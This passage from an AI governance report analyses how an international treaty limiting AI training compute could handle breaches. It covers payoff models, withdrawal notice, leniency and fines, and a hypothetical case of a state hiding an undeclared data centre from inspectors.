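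In their example, a state values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to defect wins 75 per cent of the time. They find that a perceived 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep such a state in the agreement. A simplified calculation for this report, which values both defeat and catastrophe at zero, gives 11 per cent. In that calculation, if the defector's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent because its rival's chips were still locked, the state would have to perceive a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe to stay in. If a quick response cut the defector's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the state would stay in even if it saw no risk of catastrophe.

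These chips don't exist yet in a form that rival governments would trust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that strong versions would take two to five years to develop.

### The right to resume development

In Gan's model, the prospect that a rival may resume development deters a state from cheating. The MIRI draft doesn't include this remedy. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Other members may still attack its AI facilities after it leaves. This is consistent with MIRI's belief that any superintelligence would kill everyone, since a second project would then only add to the danger. But a government that doubted this would see a breach as forcing it to choose between attacking its rival and falling behind.

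Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started building a large data centre. About 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have a longer notice period. He also warns that a government is more likely to break a treaty that leaves it too little freedom to change course.

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. Article 65 requires the country to give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. Because a dispute over urgency might not be settled before the training run ended, negotiators could write into an AI treaty that a secret advance is always urgent and that the injured side may suspend its limits at once.

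### The case for a mild response

A government that finds an illegal cluster in a company's warehouse knows far more about it than foreign inspectors do, and is more likely to report the cluster if it expects help. American aviation rules rely on the same idea. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't claim it. An AI treaty could similarly reward early reports without excusing repeated violations.

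A mild procedure also limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose there are 20 unregistered data centres with an innocent explanation for every secret AI project, and a test flags 90 per cent of the secret projects and only 10 per cent of the innocent sites. Even with this fairly good test, more than two-thirds of the flagged sites would be innocent. If each finding restarted the race, the treaty would probably collapse over a false alarm before the test flagged a secret project.

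Leniency may also keep a state in the treaty, as North Korea's history partly shows. In 1993 nuclear inspectors demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, and the government announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, after talks with the United States. A deal the following year offered fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years, and inspectors monitored it, but the government also worked in secret on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The deal broke down after the United States confronted the government about the enrichment in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

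### How large a penalty will states accept?

A heavier penalty deters more cheats, but it also makes joining riskier for states that might break the rules by mistake. An original calculation with Gan's baseline payoffs for C and R shows the trade-off. Suppose a state found in breach returns to compliance and pays a fine F, measured on the same scale as the payoffs. Inspectors catch a secret advance with probability p. With probability e they find an obedient state in breach, because of an honest error or a false alarm. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

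F ≥ (1 − p)(T − C) / (p − e)

A state gains by joining only if the benefit of the treaty is at least as large as the fines it expects to pay by mistake, which means

F ≤ (C − R) / e

The table assumes that inspectors catch half of all secret advances.

| Payoff from undetected cheating (T) | Chance of a finding against an obedient state (e) | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine a state will risk |
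|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10% | 0.9 | 15 |
| 3.2 | 20% | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 20% | 12.5 | 7.5 |

When the temptation to cheat (T) is moderate, a wide range of fines can both deter cheats and attract members. No fine can do both when T is 10 and the chance of a mistaken finding is 20 per cent. Mistaken findings make obeying less attractive compared with cheating, and joining less attractive compared with staying out.

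A committee that excused half of the innocent states would cut e from 20 to 10 per cent and make a workable fine possible again. But it might also excuse some cheats that had a convincing explanation. In this example, the treaty still works if the committee wrongly excuses up to 30 per cent of the cheats that inspectors catch. Above that, deterring cheating would require a larger fine than states would risk.

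The calculation also assumes someone can collect a fine from a great power, which is doubtful. Losing chips, or having to let a rival pull ahead for a while, would be more realistic penalties.

### What a cheat can do with extra time

The main argument against a mild procedure is that it gives a determined cheater time. How much this matters depends on the number of hidden chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach their proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The table scales up their figure, assuming larger clusters are equally efficient. It also includes 10<sup>26</sup> operations for comparison, the level above which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report a training run.

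| Hidden H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cheat with 5,000 chips could exceed the limit twice in the five days it has to reply. But it would need eight months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a few days spent on questions would do its rival little harm. With 100,000 chips, five days would be more than 40 per cent of the time needed to reach that total, though a site of that size would be hard to hide.

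The number of chips can be misleading, however, because a cheat could train a powerful model from before the treaty further instead of starting from nothing. The MIRI draft limits such training to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 5,000 chips would exceed in under six hours. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were.

While diplomats exchange letters, a cheating state's engineers can also copy the model to another site, wipe the records and move the chips. The state may learn from the questions what the other side knows. The treaty could easily allow for a week of consultation at the start of the pause in Gan's example, but not for the ozone procedure's six months.

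### A two-track procedure

A treaty could send late reports and small overruns to a cooperative committee and treat signs of a secret advance as an emergency. The hard part is telling the two kinds of case apart. Officials could argue for months about a government's motives, so the treaty should sort cases by facts they can check quickly. The design below is an original sketch.

A case goes on the cooperative track if the host reported it before anyone asked, the number of chips or operations is small, and inspectors have full access. If any of these conditions fails, the case starts on the fast track, and the host must provide the evidence to move it off. The first measures on the fast track should be ones that an innocent host can accept and the parties can reverse, since most of these hosts may be innocent. If the host refuses them, tougher measures follow automatically.

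### Test case: an undeclared data centre

Suppose two AI powers, Aland and Borland, have signed such a treaty with MIRI's training limits. An employee of an electricity company in Borland tells Aland's embassy that a disused textile mill is drawing 5 megawatts. That is enough to power about 5,000 H100 chips, but satellites can't reliably spot a site that small. Thermal images show that the building is hot day and night.

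On the first morning, Aland checks the treaty's register of chip clusters and finds no entry for the mill. Under the MIRI draft, members update the register every 90 days, so Borland could say the mill will appear in the next version. But the draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips, and nobody gave notice. Carelessness could explain one missing form, but it is harder to believe when the transfer notice, the register entry and the monitoring equipment are all missing.

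Aland sends its evidence to the treaty's technical body, where staff from both countries and several neutral ones apply the checklist the same day. Borland did not report the site, and 5,000 chips is more than the assumed limit of 1,000 for a small case, so the case goes on the fast track. Nobody votes, and neither power has a veto. At this stage, the body finds only that the site needs urgent inspection.

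Borland then has 24 hours to switch off the chips without erasing anything and to let inspectors in. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the shutdown costs an honest owner $240,000 a day, which the treaty's budget could repay if the site turned out to be harmless. If Borland complies, inspectors spend the next five days counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with factory sales records, copying the computer logs and interviewing staff. They may still have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work, a problem with verification that Scher acknowledges.

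In one version of the case, they find that a cloud company bought the chips from a bankrupt competitor and has been running an old, permitted model for its customers. The logs, sales records and electricity bills are all consistent with this. On day six the case moves to the cooperative committee. Borland registers the site, accepts monitors and gets help tracking sales of second-hand chips, and Aland never resumes development.

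In another version, Borland refuses entry, or the inspectors find blank disks or a large training run. Aland may suspend its own limits, and the other members stop sending chips to Borland. Aland doesn't have to prove what happened inside the mill, because refusing entry or erasing records is enough. If Aland thinks a renewed race would be more dangerous than the breach, it can instead demand the destruction of computing power, as Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested for Plan A.

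Borland might have an honest reason to refuse an inspection, because the mill could also hold equipment for military codes. Saddam Hussein's palaces similarly held secrets unrelated to banned weapons. The treaty could allow a narrower inspection by neutral staff, who would look only at the AI chips and their logs. If Borland refused that too, a secret project would become the more likely explanation.

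### Could the cheat pass as careless?

A prepared cheat would try to look like the cloud company. Borland's government could set up a real business as cover, run permitted models during the day and train a secret one at night. Faking the paperwork would be easy, but the logs would also have to match the electricity use and the work customers had paid for. Inspectors who got all their records from the owner would be fairly easy to fool.

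Borland could also divide the project among 20 sites of 250 chips each. Each site would be small enough for the cooperative track, but together they would have as many chips as the mill. This would slow the training but might not prevent it. The treaty should therefore count all of a country's unregistered chips together and move them all to the fast track once the total passes the limit. Decoys would be harder to deal with, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and Borland could get inspectors to use them up on empty warehouses.

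Aarne and Petrie describe another method, in which a government lets chips "go missing" and blames theft or poor records. They propose making chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence. If Borland had really lost its chips, blocking their licences would do it no further harm, so a government that objected would have to explain why. In the basic design, however, the government itself issues the licences, so they would deter Borland's government only if some other body could block them.

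The easiest way to abuse leniency might be to confess only when exposure is near. If Borland learned that the electricity worker had talked, it could report the mill an hour before Aland did and ask for leniency. A report should therefore count as voluntary only if it is made within a few days of the chips' arrival, a deadline similar to the pilots' ten-day rule.

None of these tests is reliable, so the treaty should depend on them as little as possible. Inspectors can seal the unregistered chips and delete any illegal model, whatever the owner intended. The cooperative committee would then decide only whether to add a penalty or offer help, and a cheat that fooled the committee would still lose most of what it had gained. This approach fails if Borland finished training before the electricity worker called, because the model might by then be on a disk in another city and switching off the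 mill would not recover it.
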